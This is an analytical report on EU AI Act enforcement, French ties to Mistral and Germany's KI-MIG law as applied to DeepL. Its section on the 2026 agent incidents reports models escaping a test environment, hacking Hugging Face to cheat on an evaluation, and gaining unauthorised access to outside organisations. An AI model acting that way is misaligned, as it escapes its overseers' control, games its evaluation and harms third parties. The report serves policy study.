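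Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release. The Act does not state this directly, and its wording gives developers some room to dispute this reading.

The developer's best argument for refusing the AI Office access to a model still in the lab is that the Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from an association of privacy professionals, concludes that the Act regulates only models on the EU market, which would mean the AI Office has no right to demand that access.

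Other parts of the Act are hard to reconcile with that conclusion. The duty to notify starts when a developer knows that its model will cross the threshold, which is normally before release. Article 55 requires developers to address risks that stem from a model's "development" as well as its sale and use. Article 92 does not limit evaluations to models already on the market. The Act is therefore better read as allowing the AI Office to evaluate a model with systemic risk before release, at least once the developer has notified the Commission. A company that refused such an evaluation would risk a fine, and the Court of Justice might have to decide whether the AI Office had the power to conduct it.

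The Act does not require developers to apply for approval before releasing a model. A developer can launch even if the AI Office has not answered its notification or an evaluation is unfinished. If the AI Office asked for access a few days before a launch, the developer would have to cooperate but could still release the model on schedule.

The Commission would have to issue an order to prevent that. The implementing regulation allows interim measures in urgent cases, "including preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market". The case must involve a risk of serious damage, for example to health or safety, and the evidence must show, at first sight, an infringement of the Act. The second condition may be easier to meet than it looks, because releasing a dangerous model without adequate precautions would probably break the duty to reduce systemic risks.

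This is a fairly strong power to stop a model before release. It differs from prior approval because the Commission has to act first and justify its order. Its legal basis may also be open to challenge, because the Act lets the Commission write detailed rules for evaluations and procedural safeguards for fines, and a company could argue that a ban on launching falls under neither.

### The agent incidents of 2026

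The new powers took effect shortly after an incident that showed why the EU might want them. In July 2026 two OpenAI models, including its flagship Sol, broke out of a secure test environment. They reached the internet through a software flaw its makers did not yet know about, and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. According to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), the models were trying to cheat on their evaluation. In a separate incident, an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

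Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company's blog post. He urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively, 高 (2026) reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The complaint is serious because a supervisor that depends on company blogs can learn only what companies choose to publish.

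OpenAI filed an official report on the attack, but it's less clear whether it did so before publishing the blog post. The duty to report had applied since August 2025, but in July 2026 the Commission could not yet fine a company for failing to report.

Two other incidents raised more doubts about reporting. In one, OpenAI's agents used a German-language wiki as an improvised message board. In the other, according to independent security researchers who made it public in September, the agents targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported on 18 September that a Commission spokesperson had confirmed that OpenAI sent no official report about RubyGems. OpenAI said that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks, and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim that the agents had tried to exploit security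 flaws.

Accounts conflict on whether OpenAI reported the wiki incident to the AI Office. Euractiv wrote that the company had not, but *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) cited a Reuters story in which the Commission confirmed that it had received a report. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier declined to say when the report arrived, so outsiders could not judge whether it was on time. He warned developers that incident reports were "not just a tick-box" and had to be precise about planned remedies.

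The Act does not say how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it. Euractiv suggested that OpenAI might be reading the duty narrowly and reporting only the worst case. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concluded that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. The Act's exclusion for research hardly applies to a model that escapes after its developer has released it. But if a model escapes during testing and has never been on the market, the developer can argue that the Act does not yet cover it, even though the damage to outsiders may be the same.

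### The first requests for information

The AI Office first used its new powers in the last week of August. The first letters went out on Monday 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in dealings with the EU. Two days later, Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* quoted Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, as saying that the Commission had used the powers that week. Some accounts give the date as 1 September, when the Commission confirmed the requests at a press briefing, according to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), a post on the Spanish technology blog TIC's en la Web.

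Accounts also differ on the number of recipients, depending on which requests they count. Euractiv described two sets. The first, about security, went to some developers of the most advanced models. Virkkunen wanted to know how they prevented people or AI from stealing a model, what access they gave outside evaluators, and how they monitored a model's use after release. The second, about copyright, went to more than 30 companies, including companies that had not published the required summary of their training data. Later reports that more than 30 providers received requests seem to refer mainly to the copyright requests.

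The Commission did not name the companies. Virkkunen said that some developers had received no security request because they were already in close dialogue with the AI Office. Google, Meta, Mistral, Anthropic and OpenAI did not immediately answer when Euractiv asked whether the Commission had contacted them.

The Commission's tone hardened on 11 September, when a journalist asked about OpenAI's agents. Regnier replied that it was "high time" for developers to get their models under control, and that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen noted that the Commission had not previously raised a recall in connection with specific incidents. However, Regnier was describing what the law allows and did not announce a recall.

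*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported on 14 October that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies behind the summer's incidents. Both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *AI must remain under human direction*). One subject of the requests was whether developers test their models in environments they cannot break out of. Lawyers told reporters that the research exemption might exempt such tests from the Act, so a dispute over these requests could settle how early in a model's development the AI Office may intervene.

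By early December 2026, the Commission was publicly known to have used only the least drastic of the four powers, requesting information. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had gained access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by 10 September and was testing both outside the Act's formal evaluation procedure.

### Staff and sources of information

When the powers took effect, the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people, which Stan contrasted with the task of policing the world's most advanced AI labs. Britain's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff but, unlike the AI Office, no power to compel anyone. A team of 36 can send letters to 30 companies, but evaluating several frontier models at once, with access to their weights and code, would be much harder.

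The Commission says it had built the "structures and competencies" it needed before August. The law also allows it to appoint members of the scientific panel or other independent experts, though it must check for recent ties to the developer, including contracts over at least the previous 12 months. The AI Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing. These arrangements help, but Commission staff still have to choose the models, supervise the experts and defend the findings against a company's lawyers.

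The AI Office can learn about problems from developers' own reports, and it has also opened a complaints channel for the public and a confidential one for whistleblowers. Companies that build products on someone else's model have a separate channel, described in the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). These companies may notice faults before the AI Office does, but they may also hesitate to complain about a supplier they depend on.

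### Checks on high-risk uses

The Act has separate rules for two groups of AI systems that it treats as high-risk, and these systems may need a certificate before they go on sale. One group is systems for listed purposes, such as selecting job applicants, marking exams, assessing people's credit and supporting police work. The other is AI in products that already need independent safety checks under EU law, such as many medical devices.

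Before selling a high-risk system, its provider must carry out a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as data quality, accuracy and human oversight. Who performs the check depends on the use:

| Use | Who performs the check |
|---|---|
| Most listed purposes, such as recruitment or credit | The provider itself |
| Biometrics, such as face recognition | The provider if it fully applies the official standards, otherwise a notified body |
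| Biometrics for police, immigration or asylum authorities, where an outside check is necessary | The market surveillance authority |
| AI in products such as medical devices | Usually the notified body that already checks the product |

A notified body is an independent testing organisation, often a private company, that a national authority has approved to issue certificates. A hospital supplier that builds an X-ray tool on Tern's model may need such a certificate before selling the tool. This requirement is close to prior approval of the tool, but it does not cover the model inside. A supplier that builds a recruitment tool on the same model would do its own assessment.

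These rules were due to apply in August 2026 for the listed purposes and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law, postponed the two dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, attributes the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities and assessment systems, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected. 高 reported that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission which office would serve as their single contact point for market surveillance.

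The delay did not apply to the duties on general-purpose models. Nor did it apply to a new ban on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, which took effect on 2 December 2026. Other laws still apply during the delay. A company can sell a recruitment tool in the EU without the AI Act's assessment until December 2027, but it must already obey data protection and anti-discrimination law. The X-ray tool must still meet the rules for medical devices.

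## France and Mistral

Mistral does not need the French government's permission to release a model. It is bound by EU rules, which the Commission enforces for its models. The French state still has influence because it buys Mistral's products, owns part of the company, has argued in Brussels for lighter rules and checks some uses of AI in France. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, described several of these ties under oath on 12 May 2026, at a parliamentary inquiry into France's dependence on foreign digital technology (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 42*, 2026).

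### Contracts with the armed forces

On 16 December 2025 the armed forces ministry notified Mistral of a framework agreement, which sets the terms for later orders. The ministry announced the deal on 8 January 2026. The agreement lasts three years and its value is secret, according to Army Recognition's *France Deploys Mistral AI Across Military to Accelerate Operational Decision-Making*. The armed forces, the ministry's departments and several public bodies attached to the ministry can use it. Marchandon, in *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement*, lists the Atomic Energy Commission, the aerospace research office and the navy's hydrographic service.

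Mistral said it would train its models further on defence data, and that its software would run on France's own infrastructure. The forces would therefore not depend on servers belonging to Mistral or an American cloud company. The ministry has not published a list of uses, but Army Recognition expects the army to start with staff work, such as summarising reports, translating manuals and searching maintenance records.

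AMIAD, the ministry's defence AI agency, oversees the agreement. The ministry created the agency in May 2024, with sites at Bruz in Brittany and Palaiseau near Paris. According to a paper from the ministère des Armées, AMIAD had more than 100 staff at the start of 2025 and a target of 300 for 2026, about eight times the size of the AI Office's evaluation unit. But AMIAD's job is to build and buy AI for the forces, and it has no mandate to decide whether a model is safe for the public. It had already signed a cooperation agreement with Mistral in March 2025, and the two jointly research subjects such as robotics and embedded systems, according to Mistral AI's *Through AMIAD, the French Ministry of Defense is advancing research with Mistral* (2026).

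Mensch told the Assemblée nationale that Mistral claims no oversight of how the armed forces ultimately use its products. He argued that a company lacks the democratic legitimacy to tell an army how to use technology, though it should explain how reliable its tools are. Anthropic took the opposite position in its dispute with the US government over surveillance and autonomous weapons. The French ministry thus has more freedom as a customer than its American counterpart had with Anthropic, but only over its own use of the models. The AI Act does not apply to AI systems that serve only military purposes, so the ministry also sets its own safety tests for them.

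In June 2026 the armed forces minister, Catherine Vautrin, declared defence AI an essential security interest of the nation, in a statement republished as the ministère des Armées' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026). EU treaties let governments depart from some common rules, including those on public tenders, to protect such interests. The declaration could make it easier for the French government to buy from Mistral without open competition, but it does not require the company to show anyone a new public model.

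### Civilian contracts

The largest civilian rollout with published numbers is at the public financial group Caisse des Dépôts, which announced on 4 May that it would start with nearly 40,000 licences for Mistral's tools and could reach 100,000 users during the contract (Caisse des Dépôts, 2026). It is also buying computing power. Nineteen entities, including the postal service La Poste and Bpifrance, formed a joint purchasing group for the deal, which makes Bpifrance a customer of Mistral as well as a shareholder. Olivier Sichel, who runs Caisse des Dépôts, said that support for French technology companies had to come through orders, especially public ones.

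Central government has moved more slowly. Laurent Marcangeli, then the minister for the civil service, announced a partnership to equip 10,000 civil servants. The eventual goal is to offer Le Chat, Mistral's assistant, to all 5.7 million public employees, according to Mistral AI's *French Ministry of Digital Transition* (2026). That goal still looks distant. Mensch told the inquiry that Mistral was deploying its tools across Luxembourg's central administration but doing nothing on that scale in France.

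Mensch, speaking from memory, said public orders made up about 20% of Mistral's software revenue, and French public orders about 10%. The company was aiming for total revenue of €1 billion by the end of 2026. Even if all of that came from software, French public orders would account for only about €100 million.

None of the published terms give the state a say over the models Mistral offers to everyone else. A customer that provides a tenth of software revenue could still threaten to leave, but the threat would not be very credible. France buys from Mistral largely to avoid depending on American suppliers. At the inquiry's closing session in the Assemblée nationale, a speaker cited the US block on Anthropic's latest models as proof that a foreign "kill switch" was now real. A ministry that dropped Mistral over a disputed release would probably have to return to American suppliers.

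### Shares and votes

According to Tech.eu's *Investor profile* (2026), the public investment bank Bpifrance has taken part in four of Mistral's funding rounds, which raised a total of €5.5 billion from all investors. The size of Bpifrance's stake is not public.

In September 2025, Mistral raised €1.7 billion at a valuation of €11.7 billion, including €1.3 billion from ASML (Lo Nostro, 2025, *ASML becomes biggest Mistral investor in boost to Europe's AI ambitions*). The other investors, who included Bpifrance, Nvidia and several venture capital firms, supplied the remaining €400 million and together bought about 3.4% of the company. Bpifrance therefore can't have gained more than that in the round, but it may have held more shares from earlier rounds, and it invested again in 2026.

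Besides its 11% stake, ASML got a seat on Mistral's strategic committee, according to Invezz's *Mistral AI secures €1.7 billion as ASML becomes top backer* (2025). The news aggregator Particle News reported that the founders remained the controlling shareholders. Mensch said in May 2026 that venture capital firms, which he described as American, held less than 30%.

The €3 billion round of September 2026 changed these proportions. At a valuation of €21 billion, the new money would buy about 14% of the company if it all went into new shares. An investor who held 11% and bought nothing would drop to about 9.4%, but ASML invested again and may have kept more. Tech.eu reports that Samsung co-led the round with PSG Equity, an American investor, and the Scaleup Europe Fund, which has EU backing. Mistral therefore now has public money from France, Luxembourg and the EU, but the published accounts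 of the round do not give the size of any of these stakes.

Bpifrance's influence is also hard to measure. A state body owns 49.18% of the bank, according to Bpifrance's *Rapport annuel 2025* (2026), and Caisse des Dépôts is the other main shareholder. At another hearing in the Assemblée nationale, a member of parliament complained that no complete public list of Bpifrance's holdings exists. The state's commissioner for shareholdings, Alexis Zajdenweber, confirmed this for the bank's investments in funds and called such confidentiality normal.

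In a hearing published as the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 30* (2026), Bpifrance's deputy chief executive, Arnaud Caudoux, explained what a minority investor can do when start-ups accept free computing credits from American cloud companies and then find it hard to leave. He said Bpifrance warns these start-ups and follows what they do from the boardroom, but cannot forbid them to accept the credits. He did not mention Mistral, but a minority stake in Mistral would normally have the same limits.

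The French state has no known veto or special share in Mistral. A special share gives the government rights that ordinary shareholders lack, such as the right to block the sale of strategic assets. Creating one requires a government decree, and none is known for Mistral. Bpifrance could have negotiated extra rights in a private shareholders' agreement. Such rights usually concern new share issues or the sale of the company, and it would be unusual for them to cover a product launch.

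Bpifrance has a board seat at Campus IA, a huge data centre project near Paris. *MGX, Bpifrance, Mistral AI, and NVIDIA Launch Joint Venture* (2025) announced the project. The Emirati fund MGX is the majority shareholder. Bpifrance's role includes keeping the head office in France and attracting European operators. It therefore has influence over a site where Mistral might one day rent computing power. Mensch called Mistral's own stake in the project very small.

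He also told the inquiry that Mistral turns down takeover offers and plans to list on a stock exchange eventually. If the founders decided to sell, the government would have more power through its foreign investment rules than through Bpifrance's shares.

### Lobbying over the AI Act

France had more influence over Mistral's duties while the EU was writing them. In November 2023, late in the AI Act negotiations, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for general-purpose models and proposed codes of conduct instead, initially without penalties. They argued that the law should regulate the uses of AI, where harm occurs, and that strict rules on the technology itself would hold back European developers. Mensch made largely the same argument in public.

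Negotiators rejected most of this proposal. The December 2023 agreement kept binding duties for all general-purpose models and added more for the most capable ones, but gave open-source developers some exemptions. President Macron complained a few days later that Europe would end up regulating things it no longer produced or invented. France nevertheless voted for the law in February 2024.

Critics accused Mistral of capturing French policy, meaning that the government had come to treat the company's interests as the country's. They pointed mainly to Cédric O, France's digital minister until 2022, who then became an adviser to Mistral and a shareholder. In September 2023, while still negotiating the Act, the government appointed both O and Mensch to its expert committee on generative AI. Thierry Breton, the EU commissioner in charge of the law, said Mistral was defending its business and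 not the public interest.

The criticism grew in February 2024, when Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft that included a €15 million investment. French officials had presented lighter rules as a way to build an independent European rival to American companies. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying in Brussels, argued that European start-ups had helped the American companies weaken the Act.

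The critics have good evidence that Mistral had unusual access to the government, but it is harder to show that this access determined French policy. Germany and Italy took the same position, and Macron had backed technology start-ups for years before Mistral existed. A government that wanted a national AI champion might have opposed the rules without any lobbying. Even so, the public had reason to worry when a former minister with shares in Mistral was advising the government on AI.

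In a letter on 3 July 2025, Mensch and the heads of more than 40 other European companies, including ASML and Airbus, asked the Commission to pause the main duties for two years, saying the rules were unclear and overlapped. The Commission refused the next day. A week after the letter, Mistral announced that it would sign the Code of Practice.

In November 2025 Macron and the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, called for a 12-month delay to the rules on high-risk uses. The Digital Omnibus delayed them by 16 months for listed purposes. The delay helps Mistral's customers, such as a company that builds a recruitment tool on one of its models. The Omnibus did not postpone Mistral's own duties, so the 2025 letter failed on this point.

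Mensch was still critical in May 2026, but he said Mistral could manage the compliance work, which he called tiresome. He said the company had a compliance team of five, out of about 1,000 staff. His main concern was that overlapping laws on data, copyright and AI, and separate regulators in 27 countries, might deter new companies. He also argued that complex rules favour large American companies, which can afford more lawyers and have more lobbyists in Brussels than Mistral does.

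This is a reasonable argument against complicated rules, but a weaker one against rules that apply only to the most capable models, since few new companies can afford to train those. Mistral has also asked for rules that would help it. In a policy paper, the company calls for simpler regulation and public investment in European AI. Its head of public affairs, Audrey Herblin-Stoop, told the inquiry that Mistral supports a preference for European suppliers in public purchasing. She also wanted a definition of "sovereign" cloud services strict enough to exclude companies under foreign control.

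### French supervisors and INESIA

The Commission's AI Office supervises Mistral's models. Under the AI Act, it also supervises Mistral's assistant, Le Chat, because Mistral makes both the assistant and the model it runs on. French authorities have a larger role when another company builds Mistral's models into its own products.

In September 2025, a month after the EU's deadline for naming national authorities, the French government published a plan that divides this work among existing bodies:

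- The consumer protection and competition directorate, DGCCRF, coordinates the others and acts as the single contact point.
- The data protection authority, CNIL, covers areas such as biometrics and police uses.
- The banking and insurance supervisor, ACPR, covers tools that assess whether people can repay a loan.
- The media regulator, Arcom, covers the labelling of deepfakes.

Parliament had to pass a law before these bodies could get all the new powers in the government's plan. CNIL could already act on personal data, because EU data protection law allows it to investigate Mistral, order the company to stop using data and fine it.

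A French authority investigating a high-risk tool built on a Mistral model may need information about the model itself. It can ask Mistral for the technical documentation, and if it still can't get the information, it can ask the AI Office to obtain it.

France's counterpart to Britain's AI Security Institute is INESIA, the national institute for AI evaluation and security, which the government announced in January 2025. It is a partnership of four existing organisations: the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the computer science institute Inria, the national testing laboratory LNE, and PEReN, a government team that analyses digital platforms. The prime minister's defence and security secretariat and the economy ministry's enterprise directorate steer it jointly.

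INESIA studies AI risks to national security, tests the performance and reliability of models, and helps regulators apply the AI Act. The government created it without a new legal structure, so it has no power of its own to demand an unreleased model or delay a launch. Like its British counterpart, it needs the developer's cooperation to test a model before release.

### The release of Mistral Large 4

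How much the AI Office should have heard before Mistral opened its preview of Large 4 on 6 October 2026 depends on whether the model's training took more than 10^25 operations. Its predecessor, Large 3, was probably close to that threshold. Mensch told the Assemblée nationale in May that Mistral was training its new generation of models in France, where it had the country's largest computing cluster. Large 4 may therefore have passed the threshold. If it did, and if the preview counted as placing it on the market, the timetable was as follows:

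| Public body | What Mistral had to provide | When |
|---|---|---|
| AI Office | Notice that the model would pass the threshold | Within two weeks of Mistral knowing this, probably months before the preview |
| AI Office | A safety report under the Code of Practice | By 6 October, or by 27 October if Mistral sent an interim report first |
| French authorities under the AI Act | Technical documentation | Only on request |
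| INESIA | Nothing, unless Mistral had agreed to a test | No legal deadline |
| AMIAD and Bpifrance | Whatever their contracts required | Not public |

The Act does not require the Commission to publish these notifications, so outsiders cannot easily check whether Mistral sent one. If Large 4 was below the threshold, Mistral did not have to notify anyone before the preview.

Before Mistral published the weights for Large 4 later in October, it could have withdrawn the model by switching off access. A French minister who wanted the model withdrawn would have had to persuade the company or ask the Commission to act.

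## Germany and DeepL

DeepL does not need a German authority's permission to release a translation model. Germany's new AI law, the KI-MIG, has been in force since 29 July 2026 and has not changed that. It sets out which German authorities enforce the EU AI Act and what they may do to a company that breaks it. None of these authorities has power over a general-purpose model as such.

### Why the law came late

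The AI Act required every member state to name its supervisors by 2 August 2025. Germany missed this deadline, and *The AI Act in Germany*, by Monsees and Fuß, attributes the delay partly to a change of government. The old government published a proposal in December 2024, but German bills lapse when a parliament's term ends, and the new government did not present its own draft until September 2025. The Bundestag passed the final law on 11 June 2026, and the Bundesrat, which represents the state governments, agreed on 10 July.

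The EU's ban on practices such as social scoring applied from February 2025, but because of the delay, Germany had no designated authority to enforce it for almost 18 months.

### What the Bundesnetzagentur can do

The Bundesnetzagentur already regulated energy, telecommunications, post and railways. It is now the market surveillance authority for AI wherever the law doesn't name another body. It also takes complaints from the public and acts as Germany's contact point for the AI Office.

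Most of the agency's powers come from EU product safety law. It can demand documents, inspect business premises and test a system remotely through its programming interface. Technology's Legal Edge, a legal blog, notes that inspections can be unannounced and that the government expects officials to make anonymous test purchases. If a system breaks the rules, the agency can order the company to fix, withdraw or recall it, or restrict its sale.

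A company can challenge such an order, and under ordinary German procedure the challenge suspends the order unless the authority has declared it urgent. The *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026) removes this protection for orders from the financial regulator and for certain orders about AI in medical devices and radio equipment, so companies must obey them at once.

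The maximum fines depend on the offence:

| Offence | Maximum fine |
|---|---|
| A prohibited practice, such as social scoring | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
| Most other breaches of the AI Act, including its transparency rules | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| Lesser offences that German law adds, such as giving an authority incomplete documents | €50,000 |

Public bodies pay no fines. Simmons & Simmons' *The German AI Act Implementing Law* (2026) questions whether EU law allows this, because under the AI Act member states decide "to what extent" they fine public authorities, which may not include exempting them entirely.

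The law contains one approval procedure, taken from the AI Act. A company that wants to test a high-risk system under real conditions before selling it must submit a plan to the authority and get its consent. If the authority doesn't reply within 30 days, the company may go ahead. The consent covers only the test, so a company that skips real-world testing doesn't need it. Companies that sell high-risk AI for critical infrastructure, such as power grids, must also enter it in a non-public register before putting it on the market, but this is only a notification.

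### No extra duties and no power over models

Simmons & Simmons describe the KI-MIG as purely organisational and procedural. It adds no substantive duties for companies that make or use AI, because the government had promised not to go beyond what the EU requires. The small national fines punish breaches of duties already in the AI Act.

The law covers AI systems, meaning finished products and services. The Bundestag digital committee's report, *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung* (2026), lists the authorities' tasks by chapter of the AI Act: prohibited practices, high-risk systems, transparency, and monitoring after sale. The list omits the chapter on general-purpose models because the Commission's AI Office enforces it. If a German company built an unlawful recruitment tool on Mistral Large 4, the Bundesnetzagentur could order the tool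 off the market, but not the model.

One petitioner had asked the Bundestag for a permanent authority to approve and control AI technologies that affect jobs, copyright, security or social life. The committee replied that the law partly met this request. The law creates permanent supervisors, but they don't approve releases.

### Who supervises which uses

The Bundesnetzagentur shares the work with several other bodies:

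- **BaFin**, the financial regulator, supervises AI directly connected to the regulated business of banks, insurers and other financial companies.
- **Existing product authorities** supervise AI in products they already check, such as medical devices.
- **State authorities** supervise AI that the 16 states' own public bodies use, for example in schools, and AI that media companies use for journalism or advertising.

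Bundesnetzagentur (2026) lists workplaces, critical infrastructure and education as examples of fields the agency is responsible for. The agency can act against the federal tax authorities only if the finance ministry agrees. If the two can't agree by a deadline, the ministry takes over the case and judges its own tax offices.

An independent chamber within the Bundesnetzagentur checks whether high-risk AI used in law enforcement, migration and border control, justice and democratic processes meets the AI Act's requirements. This includes biometric systems used for those purposes. The chamber does not review a judge's decision to let the police use a system in a particular case. It also has no authority over AI that the states' own bodies use. Most German police officers and judges work for the states, so this exception greatly narrows what the chamber oversees.

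The chamber consists of the agency's president and two vice-presidents. They may not take instructions from anyone, and they must report to the Bundestag every year. The opposition party Die Linke argued that the chamber probably fails the EU's test of independence, because its members also run the agency. The Greens wanted a separate body, like the one that enforces Germany's rules for online platforms. The ban on instructions should protect individual decisions, but it does not give the chamber its own budget or leadership.

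Some critics preferred the data protection authorities, which are already fully independent. The government argued that choosing them would have split responsibility among too many bodies and that, according to the Weizenbaum-Institut, a Berlin research institute, those authorities lacked experience regulating products.

### The dispute over lean supervision

Business groups wanted supervisors to see promoting AI as part of their role. DIHK (2026), the umbrella body of Germany's chambers of commerce, complained that the draft law concentrated on administration and would deter companies. It proposed a clause requiring the authorities to use their discretion to promote innovation as far as possible. The final law has no such clause, but it requires the Bundesnetzagentur to advise companies and run a sandbox, a supervised programme for trying out new systems.

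Industry shared the concern of the law's other critics about fragmentation. The KI Bundesverband (2026), an association of AI companies, warned that a company selling software to schools across Germany might have to negotiate with 16 authorities, each with its own reading of the law. Oversight is fragmented for constitutional reasons. Monsees and Fuß write that several states and data protection authorities resisted earlier plans for stronger central control, arguing that federal officials should not supervise how state police and courts use AI.

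To limit the damage, the law provides for a coordination centre at the Bundesnetzagentur, a joint committee of federal and state authorities, and an option for states to hand their supervision over to the agency. But the centre's recommendations are not binding. Simmons & Simmons point out that no body can settle disagreements between German AI supervisors, whereas the European Data Protection Board can do so for data protection authorities. A company with customers in several states may therefore get conflicting answers.

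The parties also disagreed about the supervisors' resources. The AfD, a far-right opposition party, called the law bloated and said it would require 43 new posts in the Bundesnetzagentur and €49 million a year. The Greens and Die Linke wanted more resources for the supervisors. Forty-three people would be slightly more than the AI Office's evaluation unit had in August 2026, but they would have to deal with far more products.

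The government must evaluate the new structure within 18 months, by the end of January 2028, and again by July 2029. Germany built much of this structure to oversee high-risk systems, but most duties for those systems begin only in December 2027, so the first evaluation will cover less than two months of that oversight.

### Is DeepL's model a general-purpose model?

DeepL's main AI supervisor is in Brussels if its models count as general-purpose, and otherwise is the Bundesnetzagentur in Bonn. The legal definition requires "significant generality", according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable*.

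DeepL presents its translation models as specialised, which suggests that they fail this test. Their training may well have passed the Commission's rough compute threshold, but that alone does not decide the matter. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 give the example of a model that only transcribes speech, which is too narrow to count as general-purpose even with enough training compute. Translation is a similar case, although it covers many languages and subjects.

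However, the test depends on what a model can do, and DeepL's products may not show everything its models can do. A model trained on a broad range of text and then adapted for translation may still be able to summarise documents or answer questions. DeepL also sells a writing assistant, and in 2025 it introduced DeepL Agent, which carries out office tasks on a user's instructions. The European Commission says that an AI agent will typically contain at least one general-purpose model. If one DeepL model powers all these products, it would be hard to call that model narrow.

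There are three plausible outcomes:

| What DeepL uses | Who answers for the model | Who supervises the product |
|---|---|---|
| Its own narrow translation model | Nobody under the rules for general-purpose models | Bundesnetzagentur |
| Its own general-purpose model | DeepL, to the AI Office | Usually the AI Office |
| Another company's general-purpose model | Normally that company, to the AI Office | Bundesnetzagentur |

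More than one row may apply, because DeepL could translate with a narrow model and run its agent on a broader one. The first row probably applies to translation alone. In the second case, DeepL would have the same basic duties as Mistral. The extra duties for systemic risk are unlikely to apply, since a translation company has little reason to train a model large enough to trigger them.

### Duties of a translation service

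The AI Act's transparency rules apply to DeepL's products regardless of the model's class. Toppan Digital's *Latest Update on the EU AI Act and its Relevance*, a guide for sellers and buyers of translations, lists these rules among those already in force. People must be able to tell they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. It is obvious to anyone who pastes a letter into a translation website, but a patient who hears a synthetic voice on the telephone may not realise it.

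Companies must also mark AI-generated text, sound and images in a way that other software can detect. The Act exempts systems that do not substantially alter the user's input or its meaning. A translation changes every word but should preserve the meaning, so DeepL has a good argument that its text translations are exempt. The argument is weaker for live speech translation, because the listener hears new, artificial audio. If a product imitated the speaker's voice, the people using it might also have to disclose that the audio is a deepfake. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* dates the Commission's guidelines on these rules to 20 July 2026. The guidelines do not bind the courts, which may read the exemption differently.

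Data protection law probably matters more to DeepL's daily business, because customers send it contracts, medical letters and personnel files. A company that uses DeepL to translate such material normally remains responsible for the data, and a contract must limit what DeepL may do with them. DeepL has long told paying customers that it deletes their texts after translation and does not train its models on them. Its terms for the free service have allowed it to train on users' texts.

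That difference could bring DeepL into contact with data protection regulators even if no AI authority took an interest. In the *Jahresbericht 2025*, Berlin's data protection commissioner warns that a company may be unable to remove personal data from a language model without deleting or retraining it. If a user objects before training, the company must leave that user's data out, even if it later changes its training plans. The commissioner was writing about AI companies in general, and DeepL, based in Cologne, answers mainly to the authority in North Rhine-Westphalia.

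Where DeepL stores data also matters to customers. Blockport's *EU Delays High-Risk AI Rules as DeepL Moves Hosting to AWS* reported that DeepL would move parts of its service to Amazon Web Services, which raised concerns about where data would be stored and who could legally demand it. EU law does not forbid European companies from using American cloud providers, but a ministry that chose DeepL to avoid dependence on American companies may still object and could write its own conditions into the contract.

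### If a court, hospital or border agency used DeepL

Whether a translation tool is high-risk depends on the purpose for which the provider offers it and, if the customer changes that purpose, on what the customer does with it. The tool does not become high-risk just because a public authority buys it.

| Customer | Ordinary use | Use that could be high-risk | Likely supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
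| State court | Translating routine letters | Helping a judge interpret evidence | Authority named by the state |
| Private hospital | Translating leaflets for patients | Translating symptoms within a diagnostic device | Medical device authority for the device |
| Federal border or asylum agency | Translating documents for a first reading | Judging whether an asylum seeker's account is credible | Independent chamber |

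Under the AI Act, a system used in a sensitive field can stay out of the high-risk class if it only does preparatory work, and the preamble gives the translation of initial documents as an example. This exception would probably cover an asylum agency that translates a birth certificate so that an official can decide which file it belongs in. It is less clear whether the exception would cover a machine translation of the applicant's interview if the official relied on it to find contradictions. One mistranslated date could then affect the outcome, even though the software made no recommendation.

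Once the high-risk rules apply, DeepL would have to carry out a conformity assessment before selling any tool it offered specifically for a high-risk purpose. If an agency bought the ordinary translator and turned it into a credibility test, the agency would take on most of those duties. German public bodies are exempt from fines, so the agency would not risk one, but a private supplier that broke its own duties could have to pay millions. A company that builds DeepL's software into its own high-risk product must have a written agreement with DeepL on the information and technical access it needs.

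Other laws may restrict these uses sooner. German courts must bring in an interpreter for hearings with people who don't speak German, and hospitals must protect medical confidentiality when they send patients' records to an outside company.

### State ties, and two other German developers

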